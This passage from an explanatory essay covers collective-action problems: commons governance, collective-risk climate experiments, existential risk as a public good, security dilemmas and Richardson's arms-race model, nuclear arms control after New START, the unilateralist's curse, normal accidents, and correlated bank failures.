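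| Large resources have several layers of organisation | Feasible, from city councils up to treaties |

Boundaries and penalties, the two principles that clearly fail, are the ones that deal with a user who refuses to cooperate. Ostrom did not claim that village institutions would simply scale up. Carnegie's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (2000) summarises a talk in which she named the oceans, Antarctica, the atmosphere and outer space as the traditional global commons. *Revisiting the Commons*, which she wrote with Burger and colleagues, describes large resources that depend on international cooperation as some of the hardest cases.

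A world authority might supply the missing penalties, but weak enforcement from outside can backfire. In an experimental game in Colombia, villagers decided how much time to spend harvesting a forest. Players in five villages could talk to each other. In five other villages, the experimenters imposed the ideal limit, and each player had a one-in-sixteen chance of being inspected each round. Players under the imposed limit took more from the forest than those who had only talked.

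### Games with a shared disaster

The herders lose their profit gradually. If they knew the grass would die beyond 85 animals, their incentives would change, because a herder who added the 86th would lose everything, as would the other herders. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game designed to test whether people cooperate better when they face this kind of loss.

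In an experiment, students played in groups of six, and each student received €40. In each of ten rounds, they paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to one another. If the account held at least €120 at the end, they kept the money they had not paid in. If it held less, they lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group. Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one when it was 50 per cent and none when it was 10 per cent.

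A player who pays a fair share keeps €20 if the others do the same. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep, on average, €4 when the risk is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. So the groups with a 10 per cent risk had good reason to gamble, and their failure to reach the target is poor evidence of selfishness. The 90 per cent groups are more worrying. Half of them narrowly missed the target, even though players could expect to keep five times as much by reaching it as by paying nothing and taking the risk.

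*‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (Max Planck Society, 2026) reports a later experiment in which Milinski and Stefania Innocenti of Oxford added damage during the game. Some groups lost money in certain rounds if they had paid in too little by then. These groups paid more just before those rounds but soon reduced their payments again, and they were no more successful overall. Success depended on who was in the group. About 40 per cent of the players paid very little and relied on the others to make up the difference.

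The payoffs in the 2008 game show why this can work. If two players pay nothing, the other four can still reach the target by paying €30 each, which leaves them €10, more than the €4 they could expect by giving up. If three pay nothing, the others would have to hand over all their money, so they have no reason to try. If 40 per cent of people always paid nothing, a random group of six would include at least three of them about 46 per cent of the time, which is close to the failure rate at the highest risk in 2008. The match may be a coincidence, since actual free riders usually paid something. The Max Planck Society also calls free riders a fixed type of person whom nobody can discipline. This game is weak evidence for that, especially as Ostrom's players did so well once they could talk and fine one another.

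Results also differ on whether greater danger makes people more cooperative. In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, participants played one round of a similar game each day for 28 days, and higher risk increased cooperation. *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2024) found no such effect in public goods games, where players also decide how much to contribute to a common benefit.

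### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Players in the 2008 game knew exactly how much they needed, but those in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) did not. The 400 students played in groups of ten, and each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

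In the basic version, everybody lost €15 unless the group bought 150 chips. Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In another version, the players knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten groups avoided it. In the remaining two versions, a spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 chips after the players had bought theirs. Sixteen of those 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four still had at least an 80 per cent chance of losing the money, and all four lost it. The 20 groups had proposed higher targets than the groups with a known threshold, but on average they bought only about half as many chips.

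When the threshold is known to be 150, a player who holds back the 150th chip saves about €1 and loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, and the chip pays each of them another €0.05. The buyer therefore spends €1 to gain €0.20, although the group gains €2. The players face the same incentive as the herders in Hardin's pasture, because each chip they withhold raises the risk of disaster only slightly.

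By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. This fits well with Barrett and Dannenberg's next experiment, in which four in ten groups avoided disaster when the range was 10 chips wide and none did when it was 20 (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*).

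Hurlstone, White and Newell tested 240 people in Australia, using a version of the 2008 game with proposals and pledges. Nine out of ten groups reached a known threshold of $120. When the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, only three out of ten paid that much, and the average total fell from $119 to $101. Uncertainty again reduced contributions, but by much less than in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. In the researchers' model, selfish players would have paid only about $11 between them. A perfectly united group maximising its expected earnings would have stopped at $107 and accepted a 56 per cent chance of disaster, because reducing the risk further would have cost more than it was worth. The real groups' average was close to this. Most of the danger in this game therefore came from the cost of guarding against such a wide range of thresholds, and relatively little from free riding.

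Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. Seven out of ten then paid at least $120, but with so few groups the improvement over three out of ten could be due to chance.

In a later experiment, described in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play online in groups of five, with 200 tokens per group. Every group reached a known threshold of 100 tokens, but only 64 per cent reached a known threshold of 150, so even certainty may not be enough when safety requires three-quarters of what people have. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 tokens, just 28 per cent of groups contributed 150. But contributions were not significantly lower when the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150, so uncertainty doesn't always undermine cooperation.

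All these experiments involve small sums and players who start equal. The rules also guarantee that a threshold exists, which a government facing a real danger may doubt. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) adds that misinformation can create uncertainty about a threshold, and that people who benefit from public confusion can prolong it after the science has improved. Better measurements may therefore not narrow the range of thresholds that voters and negotiators consider possible.

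Barrett and Dannenberg recommend relying less on fear of the threshold and changing the incentives directly. The treaty that protects the ozone layer changed them by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. If a country expects others to join and would lose more from the trade restrictions than it saves by free riding, it is better off joining, wherever the threshold lies. Trade restrictions partly make up for the lack of other penalties in a global commons, provided that enough countries are willing to impose them.

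### Is protection against extinction underprovided too?

Bostrom applied similar reasoning to existential risk in an early paper, describing reductions in such risks as global public goods. Nobody can be excluded from a public good, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. The forum post *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* argues that individuals have too little incentive to protect everybody, because everyone benefits from a lower chance that everyone dies, but most people care more about their own safety than a stranger's.

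Suppose a project would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and each of eight billion people would pay $1 for it. The project is worth $8 billion to humanity but only $1 to any one person, so if it costs $500 million, nobody will fund it alone out of self-interest. A country of 340 million people would value it at $340 million and might also leave it to others. But a country of 1.4 billion would gain even if it paid the full $500 million. The incentive problem is therefore extreme for individuals and much milder for the largest states. People not yet born would also benefit, but they cannot pay.

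One commenter on the post objects that safety is not a tragedy of the commons, because it resembles a lighthouse, which any number of ships can use without dimming it. Another replies that the scarce resource is risky behaviour. If the world can tolerate only a certain total risk, one person's gamble leaves less room for everybody else's. Both descriptions predict too little safety, but they suggest different remedies. An owner can protect a pasture by keeping people out, but to build a lighthouse, someone has to collect the money.

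A person who reduces an existential risk also survives, but that doesn't by itself make the effort worthwhile even if nobody else helps. In the $500 million project, the contributor benefits too, but only by $1.

Disagreement about the danger is a more serious problem. Herders can all see that the grass is getting thinner, and they can agree to fine anyone who keeps too many animals. But people disagree about which existential risks are real, and those who think a risk is imaginary will not vote for a penalty. Their opinions may also follow their interests. Smokers and tobacco company employees, for example, were less likely than other people to believe that smoking was dangerous.

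A shortage of protection can also make a single malicious actor more dangerous. For example, every government might wait for the others to pay for a system that detects new pathogens. If one person then releases a pathogen that such a system would have caught in time, that person causes the catastrophe, but the governments' failure to fund detection makes it possible.

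## Why do rivals arm when all would be safer if none did?

Herders overgraze a pasture because most of the damage falls on other herders. A state that arms to protect itself also harms its neighbours, by making them less safe, but they respond by arming too. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma. All of the states can end up poorer and in more danger than before, even if none ever meant to attack.

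Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that a family can put bars on its windows without alarming its neighbours, but states have few precautions as harmless as that. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a strong fleet, the British foreign secretary argued that it could only be meant for attack, since no naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but thinks the British often overlooked how much Germany stood to lose at sea.

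He also cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain an advantage. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off, and if both did, they would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum therefore favoured building, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

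### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Whether that missing option was realistic depends on what each government wanted most. In the prisoner's dilemma, which the firms on the lake faced, each side does best by arming while the other holds back. In Rousseau's stag hunt, by contrast, hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, so he would leave only if he feared that someone else would.

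The table shows the two games with simple scores for one state. Larger numbers are better.

| | Both restrain | Arm alone | Both arm | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, arming gains 1 point whatever the other side does, so trust doesn't help. In the stag hunt, a state that gives its rival a probability *p* of restraint should restrain too if

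4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p),

which means if *p* is above one half. Now suppose that a state which restrains alone risks conquest, and its score in that case is −5 instead of 1. The required probability rises to seven-eighths. Two governments that both want disarmament, and are each 80 per cent sure of the other, will then both arm. Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. It also explains why Britain, protected by the sea, could be more relaxed about unrest in Europe after the Napoleonic Wars than Austria, which had strong neighbours on every side.

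A stag hunt gets harder as the group grows. If each of ten hunters is 95 per cent likely to stay, independently of the others, the chance that any one hunter's nine companions all stay is only 63 per cent.

Repetition makes the prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. Suppose two states play it every year, and each will restrain itself only until the other arms. The first to arm gains 1 point that year and loses 1 in every later year, so a government that expects the rivalry to last does better not to arm. But if the other side takes five years to notice, the state that armed first gains a point in each of those years. Such agreements therefore depend on inspection. They also depend on who is in office. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, and a neighbour who is content today may not be content in ten years.

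### Weapons for defence and weapons for attack

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether states can distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If states can tell the weapons apart, a state can make itself safer without threatening anybody, and a state that buys offensive weapons reveals its intentions. Where defence is easier, a state can become much more secure while making its neighbours only a little less so. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the weapons all look alike, because even a peaceful state must then prepare to strike first, and its preparations look the same as an aggressor's.

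Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage matter more than the truth. Bismarck had won his wars quickly and with limited losses, so before 1914 most governments expected the next war to favour the attacker. They kept large military budgets, reacted sharply to each other's increases, and felt strong pressure to move first once war seemed likely. When war came, trenches and machine guns instead gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. At sea, everyone already knew that mines and submarines made attack dangerous, so both navies prepared to defend themselves.

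By 1939 the British and French had learned that lesson and expected defence to have the advantage. Their military preparations posed little danger to Germany, and war came anyway because Hitler wanted to expand. The security dilemma explains how states that want to keep what they have can frighten one another into arming, but it does not explain the behaviour of a state that wants its neighbour's territory. Restraint towards such a state may only make conquest easier.

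### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, described this mutual reaction with a pair of equations. Let *x* and *y* be the levels of arms on the two sides. Then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g.

The left-hand side is the speed at which a country's arms grow. The reaction *k* measures how strongly it responds to its rival's arms. The restraint *a* measures how much the burden of its own arms holds it back, and *g* stands for grievances and ambitions that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. If arms settle at all, both sides settle at the same level, and setting the speed to zero gives

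x = y = g / (a − k).

This works only if *k* is smaller than *a*. Take *a* = 1 and *g* = 10 on both sides, and let both start with no arms.

| Reaction *k* | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 39 | 63 | 86 | 98 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 65 | 172 | 639 | 5,360 | none |

With a reaction of 0.9, each side eventually adds 0.9 units for every extra unit on the other side. Grievances alone account for 10 units, the reply to those for 9, the reply to that reply for 8.1, and so on, for a total of 100. So nine-tenths of the weapons exist only because the other side has weapons. With a reaction of 1.1, every reply is larger than what provoked it, and the total grows without limit. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, call the first process a stabilising feedback and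 the second a destabilising one. When both are present, a modest change in their relative strength can tip a system between stability and instability.

After two years, a side with a reaction of 0.9 has 18 units and a side with a reaction of 1.1 has 22. An observer with imperfect intelligence could hardly tell which of the two races would stop.

If the two rivals differ, with reactions *k* and *l* and restraints *a* and *b*, the condition for stability becomes *kl* < *ab*. A state that reacts weakly can therefore offset one that reacts strongly. For example, if both restraints are 1 and one side's reaction is 1.5, the race is stable as long as the other side's reaction is below two-thirds. This agrees with Jervis's argument that a race will level off when defence has the advantage, because each side can then restore its security with fewer arms than its rival has just added.

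The model can also produce disarmament. Suppose the reaction is still 1.1 but goodwill has replaced grievance, so that *g* is −10. The balance point is now 100, and it is unstable. Two countries with 110 units each will keep arming, but two with 90 each will disarm to zero as each responds to the other's cuts.

Jervis notes that Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914 well, when governments reacted most sharply. It is much less useful for forecasting, because its coefficients stay fixed even as leaders learn, it sets no limit on budgets, and it doesn't predict when a race will turn into a war.

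### Do arms races lead to war?

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) examines whether disputes are more likely to become wars when they follow an arms race. For each of 99 disputes, Wallace measured how fast each side had been arming beforehand and multiplied the two growth rates, so that the result should be high only if both had armed quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

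Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, objected to how Wallace had coded his cases and built his index. *simple tests for arms races war* (2025), a teaching post on a political science blog, explains that Wallace never published the measure, that it could probably register a build-up by one side alone, and that most of his support came from the two world wars. Wallace had split these wars into pairs of opponents, which counts one war many times, since a war between three states and five others contains fifteen pairs. In his own comparison, for major powers between 1816 and 1970, Diehl found no clear relationship.

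Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested the competing measures on the different sets of disputes and found a positive and significant link in every combination. Leaving out the doubtful pairs from the world wars made little difference. The 2025 post adds a test with newer data on confrontations between established rivals, and counts a confrontation as a war if at least 1,000 people died.

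| | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (one of several tests) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Diehl's and Sample's findings differ less than their conclusions. They found almost the same rate of war after an arms race, but Diehl studied only 13 races, and so few cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 54 per cent. The best reading of the table is that disputes after an arms race become wars two or three times as often as others, though roughly three-quarters or more still end without war. In the newer data, nine wars in ten began without a mutual build-up. The post's author is still revising the measure of build-ups and warns against using it uncritically.

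Even a solid correlation between arms races and wars would not show that the weapons caused the wars, because governments arm when they expect to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked for tests that could tell whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It might be indirect if a race strengthens hardliners at home who later reject a compromise. It would be spurious if a bitter quarrel, over territory for example, caused both the race and the war.

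Invented numbers show how easily that could happen. Suppose that arms have no effect on whether disputes become wars, that 100 disputes out of 1,000 are bitter, and that 30 per cent of bitter disputes and 5 per cent of mild ones become wars. If rivals arm beforehand in half of the bitter disputes and in one mild dispute out of twenty, war will follow 18 per cent of the arms races and only 6 per cent of the other disputes. These rates are close to those in the real data. Comparing only established rivals, as the 2025 post does, removes only some of this problem, because some rivals have much worse quarrels than others.

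The opposite view is that arms keep the peace, because states don't attack when they cannot win. None of the four comparisons found fewer wars after an arms race, which counts against this view. But all four start with disputes that had already broken out, so they would miss any that strong armies prevented.

Believers in deterrence usually point to the Cold War, in which the two superpowers never fought each other directly. Jervis's theory partly supports them, since he argues that mutual deterrence, where neither side can protect itself from the other's retaliation, works much like an advantage for defence. But the record is short, because the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb only in 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since then, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 46 per cent. Seventy-seven years without nuclear war are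 therefore compatible with a risk that few people would accept, including the risk that a false alarm starts a war nobody wanted.

### The nuclear arms race

As the American and Soviet arsenals grew to their 1986 peak of 70,000 warheads, supporters of each new bomb, missile or submarine could usually defend it as an answer to something the other side had or might soon have. Jervis recalls that in the American debate about the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had such a margin of safety that a Soviet lead would not endanger it. The advocates, who won, thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the bomb first, so they saw great danger in holding back alone.

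By January 2026 the world total had fallen to about 12,187 nuclear warheads, roughly a sixth of the peak, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, including 4,012 on missiles or at bomber bases, and more than 2,000 were on high alert. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use was about 130 higher than the previous year's estimate, although part of that increase comes from better information about Russia.

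Each recent step in the arms race is small compared with the whole. China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620 in a year. Britain decided in 2021 to raise its warhead ceiling from 225 to 260, and in 2025 announced it would buy twelve aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, and Russia is doing much the same.

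The actors in this race are nonetheless few and large. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and two of them own almost 86 per cent of the warheads. Nobody chose the total, but a handful of governments made the main decisions. Any of the largest could have changed the outcome by itself, unlike a driver who burns a litre of petrol.

### What made the cuts possible?

Treaties are the obvious way for rivals to limit their weapons. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) lists the main ones. START I, signed in 1991, limited long-range weapons and stayed in force until 2009. START II would have gone further, but it never took effect. A treaty with weaker verification applied from 2003 to 2011. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on at most 700 missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year.

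Treaties cannot be the whole explanation, because arsenals peaked five years before the two sides signed START I and continued to shrink although START II failed. Some of the fastest cuts were made without a treaty. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and within days Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar steps. This resembles Richardson's model running downwards. As the Cold War ended, the grievances that kept the race going lessened, and the failing Soviet economy made the burden of arms harder to bear.

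The size of the arsenals helped too. If each side is supposed to have 1,550 warheads and one hides an extra 50, it gains an advantage of about 3 per cent, which hardly matters when either side could destroy the other many times over. If each is supposed to have ten, hiding 50 more would give it six times as many as its rival. A state with thousands of warheads therefore risks little by trusting its rival, but the risk grows as the numbers fall. This may be one reason the cuts slowed long before they reached zero.

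Inspections then reduced the time anyone could cheat unnoticed. Each government also had only one rival to watch, because there were only two large arsenals. These conditions all changed within a few years of one another, so no one can say how much each contributed. Treaties probably did more to make the cuts visible and lasting than to start them.

### After New START

The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts that inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for another year if Washington did the same. Donald Trump did not commit, because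 he wanted a new agreement that included China.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Nearly eight months after New START expired, the Kremlin said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

The main obstacle to limiting nuclear weapons is that there are now more than two rivals. An American official quoted in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) called a treaty with a single nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". Russia replies that British and French weapons should count too, and China sees no reason to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of America and Russia.

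Richardson's equations suggest that adding a third power can make an arms race unstable. If each of three states reacts with strength *k* to the combined arms of the other two, arms settle only if 2*k* is smaller than *a*. With *a* = 1, *g* = 10 and *k* = 0.6, two rivals settle at 25 units each, but three never settle, even though none has become more aggressive. If Russia and China reacted only to the United States, and it reacted to both, *k* would have to be below about 0.71 for arms to settle, compared with 1 for two states.

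China's programme also shows how hard it is to tell defence from attack. American officials believe China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. Kristensen and Korda write that the apparent purpose of deploying some warheads, together with an early-warning system, is to make sure China could retaliate after being attacked. People in Washington use the same programme to argue for more American weapons. Fox News cites a projection of about 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030, which would require China to add around 95 a year, nearly five times the estimated increase in 2025.

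The end of the treaty makes such uncertainty worse, because Russia and the United States no longer publish the figures it required. In March 2026 an American commander put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda think it is closer to 4,400. The gap of about 200 warheads is ten times the estimated growth of China's stockpile in a year, and a cautious planner will prepare for the higher estimate.

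On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits on weapons. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) proposes starting with advance notice of missile launches. Russia has such agreements with both the United States and China, but those two have none with each other. China voluntarily gave notice of two submarine missile tests, in 2024 and 2026, so it apparently sees some value in doing so. Measures like this can work in a stag hunt, where governments would prefer restraint but need reassurance that their rivals will hold back too, though they would do little about a government that wants superiority.

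A more ambitious proposal is for all three to keep to the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it loads every launcher it has, so the promise would restrict it little. Without inspections, though, the United States and Russia would have to trust China and each other to comply.

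## When do small errors add up instead of cancelling out?

The superpowers built their arsenals deliberately, but harm can also come from mistakes. Most small mistakes don't lead to catastrophe, because they stay local or cancel out. Mistakes stop cancelling out when they share a cause, or when a single one is enough to decide the outcome for everyone.

Suppose 10,000 farmers pump water from the same underground reservoir, and each misjudges the amount by about one unit a year, some too high and some too low. If the errors are independent, so that one farmer's mistake gives no clue to another's, the total will typically be wrong by about 100 units, the square root of 10,000. But suppose every farmer uses the same model of meter, which reads 0.1 units a year too low. No farmer would notice such a small error, but together they would pump 1,000 units a year more than their meters show.

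The gap widens with time. After ten years, the faulty meters will have taken 10,000 extra units out of the reservoir. The independent errors, if they also vary at random from year to year, will add up to only about 316 units.

Errors can also be loosely related. Let σ be the typical size of an error (its standard deviation) and ρ the correlation between any two errors, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The typical size of the sum of *n* errors is then

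σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

With σ = 1, this gives the following totals.

| Number of errors | Unrelated (ρ = 0) | Slightly correlated (ρ = 0.01) | Identical (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 14 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,005 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,005 | 1,000,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 between farmers' errors is too small for anyone to detect by comparing two farmers. It hardly matters among a hundred farmers, but among a million it makes the total error a hundred times larger than if the errors were independent. A large number of actors is therefore dangerous mainly when something connects their mistakes.

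### When the most mistaken actor decides

Independent errors cancel only if the outcome depends on their total or average. Some decisions are instead made by whoever is willing to go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All members want what is best for everyone, and each acts if it estimates that the benefits exceed the costs. A harmful action will still happen if just one member is too optimistic about it.

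If each actor independently has a 5 per cent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 40 per cent with ten actors and 92 per cent with fifty. A majority vote among the ten would go wrong only about three times in a million. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. When the true value is −1, a single actor has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, and the chance that at least one of four does so is about half.

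The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, because everybody else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). A careful bidder allows for this by bidding below their own estimate, and a careful actor can similarly require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally common, a lone actor should act whenever it estimates the action's value to be above zero. With two actors, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. The actors don't need to communicate, but they do need to know roughly how many others there are.

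Actors who can communicate have simpler options, such as sharing their evidence or voting. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

Many people could have introduced rabbits to Australia, but it took only one. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The damage covered much of the continent but was not global, and it resulted from a single act rather than an accumulation of small ones.

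Correlation lowers the risk here, the opposite of its effect on the farmers. If fifty actors all rely on the same study, and the study has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of them errs is 5 per cent, compared with 92 per cent if their errors were independent. Diverse opinions make an average more reliable, but they also make it more likely that somebody will hold an extreme view.

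The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block something good. If a treaty needs all ten members of a group to agree, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 40 per cent of the time. Requiring everyone's consent therefore prevents rash action but makes joint protection harder to arrange.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply published online, objects that people who acted alone have often done the world good. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may not support their principle. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have disagreed. They add that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent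 action so strongly that a bias towards it was useful. The objection is persuasive for mistakes that later successes can outweigh, but much weaker for an action that could cause a global catastrophe, because a good average over many attempts is little help if one failure is irreversible.

### Accidents in complicated systems

Small errors can also combine inside a single machine or organisation. In March 1979, several faults that would probably have been minor on their own led to a serious accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve on the reactor then opened, as it should have, but stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only whether the signal to close had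 been sent. Another instrument made it seem that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow called such events "normal accidents" in a 1984 book of that title, because they follow from the way a system is built, not because they are frequent. He had in mind systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another too quickly, and with too little slack, for anybody to step in. A nuclear reactor has both features. A university is complex, but there is usually time to correct a mistake, while a dam is tightly coupled but its workings are easy to follow.

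Engineers usually protect such systems with several safeguards. If each of four safeguards fails once in a hundred emergencies, and the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 100 million emergencies. But if a flood or a careless maintenance crew disables all of them in one emergency out of 10,000, they fail together about 10,000 times as often. Perrow added that extra safeguards make a system more complicated, which creates new ways for it to fail.

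The main criticism came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who studied what they called high-reliability organisations. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that ran for years with very few serious accidents, although they looked dangerous by Perrow's criteria. On a carrier, crews train constantly and watch each other's work, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem takes charge, whatever their rank. On this view, safety depends at least as much on how people run a system as on how it is built.

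Critics also say that Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because any accident confirms it and a long safe record only means that the accident has not happened yet. Perrow's defenders reply that aircraft carriers became reliable through thousands of landings, many of which went slightly wrong. An organisation guarding against a global catastrophe can practise with drills and small failures, but it cannot learn from repeated catastrophes. The accidents Perrow studied are good evidence that small faults can combine, but most destroyed only a plant, a ship or an aircraft, so they reveal little about how far the damage can spread.

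### When prudence makes everyone alike

A bank that lends in only one region can fail if that region has a bad year, so it is prudent to lend in many regions. If every bank does this, they all end up with much the same loans.

Suppose two banks can lend in two regions. In any year, loans in a region have a 90 per cent chance of losing nothing, an 8 per cent chance of losing a tenth of their value and a 2 per cent chance of losing three-tenths. Losses in the two regions are independent, and a bank fails if its loans lose more than 7 per cent of their total value.

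| | A given bank fails | Both banks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each lends in a different region | 10% | 1% |
| Each splits its loans evenly | 4.6% | 4.6% |

A specialised bank fails whenever its region has any loss. A diversified bank survives a small loss in one region, which costs it only 5 per cent of its loans. But both diversified banks fail together if either region has a large loss, which costs each bank 15 per cent, or if both regions have small losses, which cost each bank 10 per cent. Diversifying more than halves each bank's risk of failure but makes a joint failure nearly five times as likely.

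With these numbers, diversification makes society worse off if a joint failure does more than five times as much harm as a single one. A joint failure is worse because a surviving bank can take over many of a failed bank's customers, but if both fail, nobody is left to lend. A bank that cares only about its own survival will diversify either way, so the extra risk of a joint failure is an externality.

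*Inefficient diversification*, a theoretical paper, finds the same conflict in a model where selling off a bank's assets is costly. Other pressures make banks alike. According to VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, managers tend to follow one another because nobody fires them for doing badly at the same time as their competitors. Banks also insure each other too much, which protects each bank against its own bad luck but connects their failures.

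The financial crisis of 2008 had several of these features. Banks in America and Europe had bought securities that pooled thousands of mortgages from across the United States. Pooling protects an investor against a housing slump in one city, but not against a national one, which many investors and rating agencies thought very unlikely. When house prices fell across the country, similar securities lost value at many banks at once. Many of these banks had bought protection from the same insurer, AIG, which could not pay them all. The American government rescued AIG in September 2008, a day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy.

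Regulators in the United States closed 25 banks in 2008 and 140 in 2009, compared with three in 2007. Diversification explains only part of this. Many of the smaller banks were not diversified at all. They failed together because they had lent heavily to local property developers and so all depended on property prices. Large banks had also financed themselves with short-term loans, which frightened lenders refused to renew. Losing funding in this way can bring down banks that hold quite different assets.

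World output shrank in 2009, so the financial crisis is a clear case of combined misjudgements doing worldwide damage. But output fell by less than 2 per cent on the usual measures, far short of the fall of more than half that Bostrom counts as devastation. Governments could also step in, because the crisis destroyed wealth and confidence but not farms, factories or power stations.

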